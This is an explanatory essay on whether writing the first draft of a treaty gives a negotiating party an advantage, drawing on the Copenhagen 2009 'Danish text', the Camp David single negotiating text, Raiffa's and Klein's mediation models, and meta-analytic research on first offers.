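American pressure on inspection had some effect on what Soviet officials said. In October a scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November, after American criticism, Molotov added a call for permanent international control to his own arms proposals. The Soviet Union gave up little by this concession, since Stalin may not have expected or wanted any agreement.

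### The Danish text

The Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 is harder to judge, because some kind of agreement was within reach. Delegates already had official texts from two negotiating groups. One group dealt with the Kyoto Protocol, which required only developed countries to cut emissions. The other dealt with wider cooperation that would include the United States, which had not ratified the Protocol. Denmark held the presidency, which usually helps the parties agree rather than making its own proposals.

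Meilstrup's *The Runaway Summit* (2010), based on interviews with Danish ministers and officials, describes how the Danish prime minister's office began writing a proposal in the summer of 2009 against the advice of the UN climate secretariat and experts in Denmark's own climate ministry. Denmark had a reason to try. The environmental group NRDC's *Danish Text…What Is All the Fuss from Copenhagen* argued that delegates working on the official texts had only shortened and rephrased proposals, without trading concessions.

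Danish officials discussed their text mostly with close allies, but also with China, India, Brazil, Mexico and the Maldives. The government had decided not to hand out copies, and two ministers warned that copies would help anyone who wanted to wreck the talks. The prime minister's office sent some out anyway, because the United States, Russia and China would not attend a preparatory meeting without seeing the text first.

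On the second day of the conference, the Guardian published a version of the Danish text dated 27 November. Its article *Copenhagen climate summit in disarray after 'Danish text' leak* reported that the text would abandon the Kyoto Protocol and give the World Bank effective control of climate finance. The newspaper had also seen an analysis by developing countries, which concluded that under the text rich countries could emit 2.67 tonnes of carbon per person by 2050 and poor countries only 1.44.

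Lumumba Di-Aping of Sudan, who spoke for the main bloc of developing countries, objected that the UN talks were the only legitimate place to negotiate and that the draft would throw away the balance of obligations between rich and poor countries. In *Leaked Danish text dominates corridor talk at Copenhagen*, a report sympathetic to these objections, Raman (2009) noted that developing countries would have had to list all their measures against climate change, including those they paid for themselves, as the United States and Australia wanted. Some delegates had to ask campaign groups for a copy of the draft. Some delegates from developed countries said that hosts always consult in this way.

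Meilstrup thinks the critics partly misread the document. The leaked version was out of date and contained only half the proposal, which is why it seemed to ignore the Kyoto Protocol. Several of the angriest governments, including Sudan's, had already seen it. None of this helped Denmark. On 16 December the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, took over as president of the conference and planned to introduce a revised proposal. Negotiators accused him of producing "text from the sky", and even Britain and Australia insisted that he should not present it.

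Rasmussen's staff then wrote a new three-page document. A group of 26 leaders worked on it through the final day, and President Obama settled the last points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. The result was the Copenhagen Accord. According to a Harvard Kennedy School case study, Rasmussen put it to the full conference at three in the morning, and the conference did not adopt it as planned.

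Several people close to the talks blamed the draft. Yvo de Boer, the head of the UN climate secretariat, played it down in public. *Tempers Rise over Danish Text at Climate Summit* (Miller, 2009) quotes him calling it an informal "basis for discussion". But he later told his staff that it had "destroyed two years of effort in one fell swoop". India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, said that his Danish counterpart had privately called the leak a death blow (BusinessGreen, *Copenhagen destroyed by Danish draft leak, says India's environment minister*).

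Neither witness was neutral, since Denmark had ignored the advice of de Boer's office and India belonged to the group of countries whose demands had limited the Accord. De Boer's letter also gave other causes. According to BusinessGreen's *United Nations climate chief says Danish presidency's backing for US also derailed*, he thought the presence of 130 leaders had paralysed decision-making.

The parties' interests explain the weak terms better than the Danish draft does. *Copenhagen and the Consequences* points out that the chances of a binding treaty had already fallen that autumn, when it became clear that the US Congress would not pass a climate bill in time. In Copenhagen, the Americans would not offer more than a 17% cut in emissions from 2005 levels by 2020. China refused international verification of its emissions and any global target for 2050. The leaders got stuck on these points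 on the last day, when the Danish proposal was already dead and they were working from a different document. It's hard to see how a better Danish draft could have changed either position.

The draft may have mattered more for whether the conference adopted the result. When Rasmussen presented the Accord, developing countries refused to accept a document that a small group had negotiated in secret, much the same complaint they had made about the Danish text ten days earlier. A host they still trusted might have got the same weak Accord adopted. However, the leaders' private meetings on the last night could have provoked that complaint without any leak. Mother Jones (2009) called the leak story overblown but said there were serious questions about Denmark's leadership.

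### The reply from those who think drafts matter

Supporters of the first view can accept most of this and still think that a government should draft. They can fairly say that the Baruch Plan is a poor test, because no draft could have produced a treaty if Washington and Moscow would not both sign any version. Their claim is about negotiations in which everyone would accept any of several treaties. In the inspection example, power confines the result to 8 or 9 once D has its own scheme, and the drafter chooses between them. When neither side has a good alternative, the drafter can choose from a wider range of results. Most treaties also contain many articles on which no strong state will bother to use its power.

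The Danish case can support their side too. According to the blog Global Warming is Real, Meilstrup calls the text "quite fair and balanced" in his book and argues that a more diplomatic presentation would have led to a much stronger outcome. Meilstrup worked for a Danish think tank that had helped rally business support for the summit, so he may have been generous to the host. Still, anyone who blames the leak for the collapse accepts that a draft can change the result, though in this case to its author's disadvantage.

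They would also say that drafting is one way strong states use their power. If so, the trade agreements that large economies appear to have written almost alone are evidence for both views. To show that drafting adds nothing, a researcher would need cases in which a strong state let another government draft and did just as well. The arms resolution of December 1946 is a small example. The Americans wrote the draft, and the Soviet Union still got most of the wording Molotov wanted.

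## The view that a single text in neutral hands serves all sides

Supporters of the first two views assume that one of the parties writes the opening text. Supporters of the third prefer that a mediator write a single document and revise it until neither side can suggest an improvement that the other will accept. They argue that no party then gains an advantage from having written the text.

Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits the method to Fisher, a Harvard law professor who also advised governments. But Fisher and his co-author William Ury attributed the idea to another international lawyer, Louis Sohn. Their guide *Getting to Yes* (1981) made the method famous as the one-text procedure.

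### How the procedure works

Fisher and Ury's illustration is a married couple who want to build a house and have each settled on a different design. If an architect asked them to give up features one at a time, they would probably argue over every window. In the book, the architect asks why they want those features, then shows them a series of sketches to criticize. For a treaty, the procedure has five steps:

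1. The mediator asks each party about its interests, meaning the reasons behind its demands. In the fishing treaty, A may want 60,000 tonnes because its canneries stand idle in winter, and a quota may be a poor way to keep them open. Asking about reasons early stops the parties from committing themselves to figures that they would later be embarrassed to give up.
2. The mediator writes a rough text and tells both parties that nobody is committed to it. Neither can dismiss it as the other side's proposal, as American pedestrians did with the arms plan they thought was Gorbachev's, and neither has a draft of its own to defend.
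3. The mediator asks what is wrong with the text, not whether the party accepts it. A negotiator who accepts an article early has made a concession and received nothing for it, so the safe answer is no. Criticism costs less, and it shows the mediator which interests the text has missed.
4. The mediator redrafts and asks again, as often as necessary. The parties don't have to bargain over each change or approve one article before they know what the others will contain.
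5. When the mediator can't improve the text any further, each party has to say yes or no to the whole of it. A party can make its yes depend on the other's. This prevents either side from pocketing the articles it likes and reopening the rest.

The last step gives the mediator much of the power that the agenda setter had in Romer and Rosenthal's model, because parties that badly need an agreement may accept any of several texts. Fisher and Ury also point out that a party can start the procedure itself, without anyone's consent, by preparing a draft and asking for criticism. Such a party may sincerely want comments and still favor its own side in the draft.

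### Camp David before the American draft

The book's main diplomatic example is Camp David, the presidential retreat where Jimmy Carter mediated between Egypt and Israel from 5 to 17 September 1978. Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula, the West Bank and Gaza since the 1967 war. The Egyptian president, Anwar al-Sadat, wanted Sinai back, along with Israeli commitments on the Palestinians. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, wanted to make peace with Egypt but also to keep Israel's settlements.

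The surviving evidence is patchy. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, an introduction to the State Department's published documents, nobody has found official records of the American delegation's internal discussions. The Office has found only one contemporaneous record in official files of meetings that Carter attended, a set of skeletal notes from the last afternoon. Historians have to combine the drafts with a day-by-day summary by the National Security Council staff and with memoirs, mainly those of Carter and his Middle East adviser William Quandt. Carter's judgements of the other two leaders therefore influence much of the account.

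When the summit began, the American diplomat Roy Atherton had already spent eight months working towards an outline declaration of principles, according to the Center for Israel Education's *September 7, 1978*. Carter wanted more. The Office of the Historian's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace* quotes his diary entry of 31 August, in which he complained that his briefing books "had set our expectations too low".

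Carter nevertheless told Sadat on the first day that he would hold back any American proposal until the two leaders had explored their differences. This went badly, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, the day-by-day record with notes from the memoirs. On 6 September Sadat presented an Egyptian paper. Begin told the Americans the next morning that it "smacks of a victorious state dictating peace to the defeated". He wanted Sadat to withdraw it, but Carter persuaded him just to call it unacceptable. Begin then went through the paper refuting dozens of points. After two more meetings that day, which Carter found very bitter, the three leaders held no further negotiating session together.

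Begin was arguing against demands that Sadat did not expect to win. According to Quandt, Sadat had privately given Carter three typed pages of concessions he was ready to make. Sadat could hardly offer them to Begin while Begin was attacking his paper. A mediator's text should solve this problem, and on 8 September Carter told both leaders that the Americans would write one.

### The American text

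An assistant secretary of state, Harold Saunders, wrote the first American draft, *A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David*, on 9 September. Among other things, it contained:

- Egyptian sovereignty over Sinai, with a peace treaty to follow;
- an elected government for the West Bank and Gaza during a transition of up to five years;
- a freeze on new Israeli settlements "during these negotiations";
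- a settlement based on UN Security Council Resolution 242, "including the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war".

Some of the American wording came from Egypt. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 8 September records a remark to the Egyptians that a coming paper, apparently the American one, would "draw heavily on the Egyptian document". Sadat's paper, *Framework for the Comprehensive Peace Settlement of the Middle East Problem* (reproduced in the online archive ibiblio), had called the region the "cradle of civilization" and hoped to make it "a shining model of coexistence and cooperation among nations". Saunders kept the first phrase and changed the second to "a model for coexistence and cooperation among nations". Begin had wanted Sadat to withdraw his paper, but eleven days after first seeing it, he signed an agreement that contained both phrases.

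Egypt got less from its harder clauses. Saunders included a commitment to accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which the Egyptians had raised in their paper. When the Americans asked where the idea came from, Sadat's adviser Osama el-Baz cited at least 100 agreements in the court's yearbook but admitted that none was a peace treaty. The signed agreement obliges Egypt and Israel to settle disputes peacefully but does not mention the court.

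The Israelis received the American text on the afternoon of 10 September and argued with Carter about it until three the next morning. The Americans revised the text in response to Israeli proposals before showing it to Sadat. The Egyptian delegation saw the revised version as a retreat from earlier American positions. If the Americans had gone to Sadat first, the Israelis might have made the same complaint.

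The Americans also had trouble telling criticism of the draft from acceptance of it. On 11 September the Egyptian foreign minister, Mohamed Ibrahim Kamel, complained to the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, that the draft did not mention a return to the 1949 armistice lines with minor changes. Vance replied that Sadat had already agreed to the language. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that evening, Kamel answered that Sadat was "shy" and polite, and had agreed only to pass the paper to his delegation for comment.

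By 13 September the Americans had stopped drafting alone. Carter worked on the text with el-Baz and Begin's legal adviser, Aharon Barak, in two sessions totalling nearly eleven hours, and Vance continued with them the next day. Vance also carried specific wording between the delegations. In an Israeli record of 14 September from the Center for Israel Education (2018), he explains that the Americans had asked Egypt to accept an addition Israel wanted to a clause on the Palestinians, and that Egypt had refused. This is closer to ordinary bargaining through an intermediary than to the architect's sketches.

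Sadat nearly left on 15 September. He worried that if he signed an agreement with Carter and Begin did not, later negotiators would treat it as the starting point for further Egyptian concessions. By Carter's account, he persuaded Sadat to stay by promising that if either government rejected any part of the agreement, none of the proposals would remain in effect. Fisher and Ury's final step depends on the same assurance.

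### One clause that changed and one that stayed vague

The phrase about the "inadmissibility" of acquiring territory by war came from the preamble to Resolution 242, which the Security Council adopted after the 1967 war. Egypt wanted the phrase because it implied that Israel must give back the land it had taken. Begin objected to it at length on 12 September, two days after arguing with Carter about the resolution.

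The signed text, the United Nations' *Framework for Peace in the Middle East* (1978), instead bases peace on Resolution 242 "in all its parts". Begin no longer had to sign a sentence containing the phrase, and Sadat could point out that those parts include the preamble. The negotiators also attached the resolution to the agreement. A mediator can find this kind of solution more easily than either party, because an Egyptian who suggested removing the phrase would have seemed to abandon the principle.

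The other clause, paragraph 1(c), dealt with the permanent status of the West Bank and Gaza. Saunders had written that Resolution 242 would govern the talks on that status, including Israeli withdrawal and boundaries. Samuel Lewis recorded in *Handwritten Note Prepared by the Ambassador to Israel*, from 16 September, that the Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, refused any wording that implied negotiating borders with Palestinians or Egyptians. Vance insisted that the final status was inseparable from boundaries with Jordan.

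Early the next morning the Israelis took the paragraph away, so one of the parties redrafted perhaps the hardest clause of the summit. The signed version provides for two sets of talks, one on the final status of the territories and one on a peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. It then requires "the negotiations" to follow Resolution 242 and settle boundaries, without specifying which negotiations. Israel could take this to mean only the talks with Jordan, and Egypt both.

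The negotiators also dropped Saunders's article on Jerusalem. Sadat and Begin stated their positions in separate letters to Carter, which the Jewish Virtual Library reproduces in *Letters Accompanying the Documents Agreed at the Camp David Meeting* (1978). Both letters call for an undivided city, but Begin's also calls it the capital of Israel.

Moving the settlement freeze out of the text worked less well. Carter believed that on the night of 16 September Begin had promised to build no new settlements in the West Bank during the talks on self-government. Begin maintained that he had promised a freeze of only three months. A sentence in the framework could have settled the matter, but Begin might then have refused to sign.

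### The separate text on Sinai

On 12 September Dayan suggested to Vance that they separate the West Bank from Sinai, where he thought the disagreements looked insoluble, to avoid a complete breakdown. Vance said this would not work. The same day, Carter became confident that both leaders would accept a general proposal on Sinai, and he wrote one on a yellow pad in about half an hour. Sadat read it that afternoon and asked for only two changes, to the width of a demilitarized zone and the timetable.

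Carter's *Draft Framework for a Settlement in Sinai* lists the issues for a peace treaty, including Egyptian sovereignty, free passage for ships and limits on troops. The annotated copy in *Framework for a Settlement in Sinai* shows that he first wrote that there were no preconditions for starting the negotiations, then struck this out. The deletion was sensible, because two days later Sadat told him that Israel would have to agree beforehand to give up its settlements and military airfields in Sinai.

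The settlements almost prevented an agreement. Begin had told Carter's national security adviser that his right eye would fall out before he agreed to dismantle one. The wording on withdrawal changed as follows:

| Text | What would leave Sinai |
|---|---|
| Saunders's draft, 9 September | "all Israeli forces and settlements" |
| Carter's draft, 12 September | "Israeli personnel" |
| Signed framework, 17 September | "Israeli armed forces" |

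Begin agreed in a letter to let the Israeli parliament decide about the settlers. Sadat wrote in his own that he would not negotiate a treaty unless the parliament approved their removal, which it did ten days later. As with Jerusalem, each leader used a letter to state a position that the other could not sign.

According to DocsTeach's educational page *Jimmy Carter's Handwritten Notes About a "Framework for a Settlement"*, Carter's draft became the second of the two agreements signed on 17 September. Much of the draft survived, including the limit of one Egyptian division near the Suez Canal. Carter had listed the airfields under their Israeli names and then written Arab place names above them, and the signed version uses the Arab names. He had spent a week listening to both sides, so the draft's survival may reflect his foresight more than his influence.

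### Were there 23 drafts?

Fisher and Ury wrote that the Americans produced some 23 drafts in 13 days, and writers on negotiation often repeat the figure. The day-by-day summary and its notes give no total. The published documents include or mention versions of the main framework from 9, 10, 11 and 12 September and describe more drafting on 13, 14, 16 and 17 September, which suggests at least eight versions. The Sinai text had perhaps four versions. Twenty-three is plausible if every retyped page or partial revision is counted, but these documents don't confirm it. Lewis kept a file of successive drafts, so a historian could probably settle the question by deciding what counts as a draft and counting them.

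### What the leaders signed

The two documents of September 1978 were frameworks, not peace treaties. The first set out a plan for Palestinian self-government and wider peace talks, and the second outlined a treaty that Egypt and Israel hoped to conclude within three months. They signed the treaty on 26 March 1979, after six more months of negotiation. Its preamble, in the copy published by the MFO, the peacekeeping force in Sinai, reaffirms the first framework. The treaty changed some details of the second, for example by allowing Egypt four battalions of border troops in the middle of the peninsula instead of three.

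The treaty has lasted, which is why supporters of the one-text procedure cite Camp David so often. The plan for Palestinian self-rule did much worse, and Stein (2010) notes that self-rule did not begin until after the Oslo Accords of 1993. The vague wording of paragraph 1(c) was not the only cause, because Jordan and the Palestinians declined to join the talks it provided for. Stein also thinks that the months of American diplomacy before the summit were a major reason for its success. If he is right, much of the success that Fisher and Ury credit to the procedure was due to that preparation.

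### Raiffa's formal version

Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision theorist, described the single negotiating text more exactly in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982). He had seen one used about ten years earlier, when scientists from East and West were writing the charter of an international research institute. They had several rough proposals and were thoroughly confused, so they asked Solly Zuckerman, a British government scientist, to combine them into one text. His text left many terms open for the negotiators to adjust.

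In Raiffa's version, each party scores every possible text by its own standards, and no revision may leave any party worse off than the previous text. The process ends at the efficient frontier, the set of texts that nobody can change to benefit one party without hurting another. Raiffa thought that negotiators often stop before reaching it, and that a mediator could help them continue.

Suppose the frontier consists of all texts where A's and B's scores add up to 100. If the mediator's first text gives A a score of a and B a score of b, neither side can end with a lower score, so A's final score must be between a and 100 − b.

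| First text (A, B) | A's possible final scores | A's score if they share the gain equally |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 40) | 20 to 60 | 40 |
| (40, 20) | 40 to 80 | 60 |

The parties' scores add up to 60 under either first text, which leaves 40 points to gain. If the parties share the gain equally, each adds 20 to its starting score, so A ends 20 points higher when they start from the second text than when they start from the first. The starting text limits the possible outcomes even if the person who wrote it didn't care who won. A mediator who wants to be fair therefore has to consider the first text as well as the revisions, but may not know the parties' scores well enough to see that the first text favors one of them.

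The later revisions also affect how the gains are divided. From (20, 40), one mediator could move to (40, 42), then (52, 44) and finally (55, 45). Another could move to (22, 60), then (26, 68) and finally (30, 70). Both mediators follow Raiffa's rule at every step, but A ends up with 55 under the first and 30 under the second.

What the parties could get without an agreement limits how much the starting text can affect the outcome. If each would score 45 after an impasse, neither will accept less than 45, so any agreement must give A between 45 and 55, whichever text the talks start from. A good alternative to agreement therefore protects a party from a mediator's draft, as it does from a rival's.

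Camp David probably did not follow Raiffa's rule. The change from "inadmissibility" to "in all its parts" helped Begin and, taken alone, left Sadat worse off. The rule would allow this only if the same revision gave Sadat something at least as valuable elsewhere, and the Egyptians' complaints about the text of 11 September suggest they did not think it had. In practice, mediators may have to ask a party to accept a worse draft for a while, in the hope of making up for it later.

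### Simulated mediators

Computer scientists have studied what happens when parties will or won't accept such temporary losses. In 2003 Mark Klein and colleagues simulated a mediator and two negotiating programs, and later researchers have reused their method. *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019), which applies it to the choice of channels for Wi-Fi networks, sets it out in five steps:

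1. The mediator generates a random contract.
2. It sends the contract to the negotiating programs.
3. Each program votes to accept or reject it.
4. The mediator uses the votes to write a new contract and sends that out in turn.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the mediator declares a final agreement.

The programs give no reasons for their votes, so this mediator learns far less than Fisher and Ury's architect does.

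Klein and colleagues used contracts with 100 clauses, each either included or left out. This allows 2¹⁰⁰ contracts, or about 10³⁰, far too many for the mediator to try all of them. They represented each program's preferences with an influence matrix, a table of how much the clauses affect one another's value. For instance, a clause on satellite trackers may be worth more to A if the treaty also allows A to inspect B's boats.

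The study compared two ways of voting. A hill climber rejects any contract that is worse for it than the last one both sides accepted. An annealer may accept a worse contract, often at the start but rarely near the end. The usual rule is to accept a loss of d points with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time. At a temperature of 10, the annealer accepts a loss of 5 points about 61% of the time. At a temperature of 1, it does so less than 1% of the time.

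The fishing treaty shows why this matters. Suppose the current text is worth 40 to each state, and the mediator changes one clause at a time. The scores are invented:

| Text | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Current text | 40 | 40 |
| With trackers on B's boats | 50 | 35 |
| With A's ports open to B | 35 | 50 |
| With both clauses | 45 | 45 |

If both states vote like hill climbers, B rejects the trackers, A rejects the open ports, and they stay at 40 each. If both are annealers, B may accept the trackers for a while, A may then accept the open ports, and they reach 45 each. But if B is an annealer and A is a hill climber, B accepts the trackers and A refuses to open its ports, which leaves A with 50 and B with 35.

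Klein and colleagues found the same pattern in their much larger contracts. Two annealers came close to the best joint result, but a hill climber did well at the expense of an annealer. Each party therefore had a reason to be stubborn, although both did better if both were flexible. A neutral mediator does not remove this prisoner's dilemma, because the mediator can only work with the votes the parties choose to give.

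These simulations can't show how much the first text matters, since the mediator picks it at random and it favors neither side on average. But they suggest that parties who tolerate early losses, which Raiffa's rule would forbid, can move well away from a bad starting text. They also assume a mediator whom both sides trust, and *Evolutionary-aided negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) notes that one may not be available.

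### The mediator's own interests

Carter described his role at Camp David as "mediator and active negotiator", and he arrived with views on most of the terms. His private list from before the summit, *Personal Note Prepared by President Carter*, includes an end to Israeli military rule in the West Bank, no new settlements there, and full Egyptian sovereignty in Sinai. All three were in Saunders's draft a few days later. Carter also wrote that failure might mean the United States and Israel would "lose control" in the Middle East. He must have cared both whether the parties reached an agreement and which one they reached.

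*Camp David Negotiations*, the Jewish Virtual Library's diary of the summit, records a complaint on 8 September, before Saunders had written anything, that the Americans had stopped mediating and taken sides. A week later, Carter told Sadat that they were determined to produce a document "that we can both sign", and that he hoped Begin would sign it too. Carter was negotiating a text with one party and hoping the other would sign it, which makes it hard to call him neutral.

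Carter did not get everything he wanted in the text, however. He had put the "inadmissibility" principle on his own list but gave up the phrase when Begin resisted. He also gave up the written freeze on settlements. He probably wanted an agreement of some kind most of all, and a mediator in that position may lean towards whichever party seems more willing to leave without one. Carter later thought that Sadat had trusted him too much and that Begin had not trusted him enough. Sadat's early list of concessions gave Carter a good idea of how far he could push Egypt, but he had to find out Israel's limits by arguing with Begin.

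The Americans could also reward concessions. Carter's list includes possible inducements to Israel, such as more military credits, arms sales on the same terms as NATO members and a mutual defense pact. During the summit the Americans repeated their commitment to Israel's security and offered equipment, and they later helped to build two air bases to replace those in Sinai. In Raiffa's terms, such offers move the frontier. If American aid raises the total from 100 to 120 points and A and B can divide the extra points in any way, a first text of (20, 40) lets A end up with between 20 and 80 points, instead of between 20 and 60. Camp David therefore can't show how well the procedure would work for a mediator who could offer only a draft.

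Some scholars of mediation think this kind of involvement helps. Saadia Touval argued in the 1970s that parties may accept a biased mediator if they expect it to get concessions from the side it favors. Sadat had good reason to want the Americans as mediators for that purpose, since nobody else had as much influence over Israel. Both leaders also signed the final text when they were free to refuse it, so they presumably preferred it to the alternative.

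Carter's list twice includes "No independent Palestinian state", the second time under the heading "We have already decided". Saunders's draft accordingly provided for an elected Palestinian authority and consultation about the future, but not for a state. Egypt and Israel could criticize every version of that article over the next eight days, but nobody asked the Palestinians for their objections because they had no delegation at Camp David.

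## Whether experiments on first offers apply to treaty texts

Psychologists can run a small negotiation hundreds of times, choose who makes the first offer each time, and compare the results. Historians of treaties can't make that comparison, because they can't rerun a negotiation like Camp David with an Egyptian first draft instead of the American one. However, participants in the experiments usually bargain over a single price, while a treaty is a long text that many governments negotiate over months or years.

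### The standard experiment

In one well-known task, one participant plays the seller of a pharmaceutical plant and another plays the buyer. Each reads private information about the plant and their own price limit. In one version, the buyer can pay at most $25 million. The researchers choose who makes the first offer, and the two sides then bargain only over the price. The researchers then compare the deals in which the seller made the first offer with those in which the buyer did.

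Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler reported three experiments with buyers and sellers in *First offers as anchors* (2001). In all three, whoever made the first offer got the better outcome, and that offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on information inconsistent with the offer, which in the first experiment was the alternatives the first bidder would have if the talks failed.

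Researchers usually express such differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Petrowsky and colleagues report that in the first experiment, going first had an effect of 1.25 on counteroffers when the other side did not think about the opener's alternatives, and 0.28 when it did. They list the three sample sizes as 38, 32 and 40, which are small enough that the exact values deserve little weight.

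### Going first and asking for more

Petrowsky and colleagues pooled 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. They separated two questions that advice on negotiation often treats as one: whether a party does better by making the first offer than by waiting for the other side's, and whether a party making the first offer does better with an ambitious offer than with a moderate one.

For the invented treaty on fishing in a strait, the first question requires comparing a draft by state A with a draft by state B. The second requires comparing a draft in which A asks for 60,000 tonnes with one in which A asks for 50,000. Only the first comparison measures a first-draft advantage, since the second is about what A should write when it is already the drafter.

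| Estimate of g (95% interval) | Moving first instead of second | Ambitious instead of moderate first offer |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.42 (0.20 to 0.65) | 1.14 (0.73 to 1.55) |
| One issue | 0.55 (0.22 to 0.87) | 1.19 (0.74 to 1.64) |
| Three or more issues | 0.21 (−0.18 to 0.59) | 0.68 (0.29 to 1.06), from three studies |
| Corrected for publication bias, selection model | −0.03 (−0.45 to 0.40) | No bias detected |
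| Corrected for publication bias, Bayesian method | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.50) | 0.56 (−0.02 to 1.19) |

If A and B negotiated their treaty many times and A's quota varied with a standard deviation of 5,000 tonnes, an effect of 0.42 would give A 2,100 tonnes more for drafting first, and an effect of 0.21 would give it 1,050 more. Asking for a lot instead of a moderate amount would add 5,700 tonnes, based on the uncorrected estimate.

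The size of the effect depends on how far apart the researchers set the two offers. Petrowsky and colleagues found that each extra percentage point between them added about 0.045 to g, so two offers 10% apart would give about 0.45. The largest single result, a g of 17.09, came from people who read about an opening price of either $350,200 or $150,200 and then named a counteroffer. With opening prices that far apart, it is unsurprising that the counteroffers differed. The average of 1.14 therefore confirms that recipients respond to the opening number, but a government can't use it to predict how many tonnes a bolder draft would bring.

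The review also found a strong correlation between first offers and final prices (r = 0.62). The correlation is weaker evidence because a seller in a good position may both ask for more and get more, as strong states may both write the drafts and get good terms.

### What ambition costs

Ambitious first offers led to more impasses (g = −0.42) and left the recipient less satisfied (g = −0.40). Both estimates were fairly robust when Petrowsky and colleagues checked for publication bias. But the impasse estimate rests on only 13 results from seven studies, all from single-issue negotiations.

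Under a standard conversion, a g of 0.42 multiplies the odds of an impasse by about 2.1, which would raise a 10% risk to about 19%. In the earlier fishing example, A keeps 20,000 tonnes if the talks fail, so a moderate draft with a 90% chance of getting A 40,000 tonnes is worth 38,000 on average. If an ambitious draft raises the risk of impasse to 19%, it has to win A about 42,200 tonnes to do as well, because 0.81 × 42,200 + 0.19 × 20,000 is roughly 38,000.

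The ambitious draft is therefore worthwhile if it adds more than 2,200 tonnes, or 0.44 standard deviations. The uncorrected estimate of 1.14 is well above this threshold, and the Bayesian correction, at 0.56, is slightly above it. Another correction, which is less reliable when results vary this much, gives 0.32, which would make the ambitious draft a mistake. The numbers for the fishery are invented, but they show that the choice of draft can depend on how far one trusts the published studies.

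Experiments can miss this drawback because only deals produce a final price. In a 2012 experiment included in the review, Schweinsberg and colleagues compared opening offers of £280 and £140. Among the 35 cases with a final price, the higher offer did much better (g = 5.38). With impasses included, it did worse (g = −0.50).

Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School has criticized earlier research on these grounds, according to the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*. He adds that study participants may be keener to reach agreement than real negotiators are. This seems likely for treaties, because a student in a laboratory negotiation probably wants a deal, while some governments attend treaty talks hoping the talks will fail.

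The recipient's dissatisfaction probably also matters more in diplomacy than in the experiments. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) reports that people who received an extreme first offer became less willing to negotiate with the same person again. In a simulated market, the tactic also led to more impasses and lower total profits. Of the 374 results in the review, 357 came from one-off encounters, in which an angry counterpart can do little afterwards. A government that feels cheated can delay ratification, carry out the treaty grudgingly, or remember the episode when the next treaty is negotiated.

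### Why the first-mover estimate is fragile

The row for three or more issues is the most relevant to treaties, and its interval for moving first runs from a small disadvantage to a fairly large advantage. This does not show that extra issues remove the advantage, because the difference between simple and complex negotiations was not significant on this measure (p = 0.359) and there were too few studies for a reliable test.

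When Petrowsky and colleagues combined moving first, ambition and the correlation into one analysis, they did find significantly smaller effects in negotiations with more issues. They also conclude that opening ambitiously helps on average even in complex negotiations. This may be right, but the support comes mainly from the results on how much people ask for. The multi-issue studies don't settle whether moving first helps by itself.

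The results of those studies also conflict, and only eight of them contribute to the estimate of 0.21. In one, Cotter and Henley had negotiations over seven issues, and nine of the ten reported results favored the party that moved second. In another, Gunia and colleagues had people in Thailand negotiate four issues, and the first mover did better on all nine measures. An average of such results is a poor guide to any particular negotiation. Across all the studies of moving first, Petrowsky and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of true effects range from −0.32 to 1.16.

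Publication bias is a further problem. Journals are more likely to publish striking results than null ones, so the average of the published studies tends to be too high. The review applied seven methods to detect or correct for this. Two methods suited to results that vary between studies put the effect of moving first at −0.03 and 0.10, neither distinguishable from zero. Two less suitable methods gave −0.13 and 0.32. A separate test found no sign that researchers had manipulated their analyses to get significant results, and the authors conclude that first offers have real effects of at least small to moderate size.

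That conclusion is better supported for making an ambitious offer than for moving first. The average person who opens a negotiation may gain something by it, but after these corrections the gain could easily be close to zero. The studies of ambitious offers give a lawyer little reason to expect an advantage from writing a moderate first draft.

### Two larger experiments

Petrowsky and colleagues checked their findings with two experiments, publishing the hypotheses in advance. In the first, 1,052 Americans recruited online played the buyer of the pharmaceutical plant. The buyer's limit was $25 million, and each participant received an opening offer of $21 million, $26 million, $31 million or $36 million. In the second, 1,069 people played the buyer of a café, with several issues to settle and some room for trade-offs.

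The seller in both experiments was a script that rejected anything below its own first offer. Participants, acting as buyers, could make up to four counteroffers, and the researchers used the last one as a stand-in for the final price. A higher first offer led to higher counteroffers in both experiments. It also lowered buyers' satisfaction and their estimate of the chance of a deal.

| Change for each step up in the opening offer, in standard deviations | Plant (one issue) | Café (several issues) |
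|---|---|---|
| Last counteroffer | +0.50 | +0.38 |
| Expected chance of a deal | −0.40 | −0.34 |
| Buyer's satisfaction | −0.43 | −0.39 |

The gain to the seller was significantly smaller in the café negotiation. The drawbacks were slightly smaller too, but those differences could have been due to chance. If the same pattern holds for still more complex talks, an ambitious drafter might benefit much less but still face most of the drawbacks.

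These experiments are large and careful, but they can't support the estimate for moving first. Every participant was a buyer who received an offer, so neither experiment tested what happens when the buyer makes the first offer. The results also did not fully fit the theory of anchoring, since buyers who received higher offers reported thinking less about the plant's good points. The researchers suggest that anger may have interfered.

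### Openings that give too much away

In some experiments, negotiators who made the first offer did worse. Loschelder and colleagues (2014), in *The first-mover disadvantage*, varied what the opening offer revealed. The opener did better, as usual, when the offer contained only issues on which the parties' interests were opposed, but did worse when it also revealed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing.

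A job candidate and a recruiter, for example, may both want the candidate to work in a certain city. If the candidate opens by asking for that city, the recruiter can pretend to be reluctant, then agree in exchange for a lower salary. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When to Make the First Move*, people who received such opening offers won more concessions.

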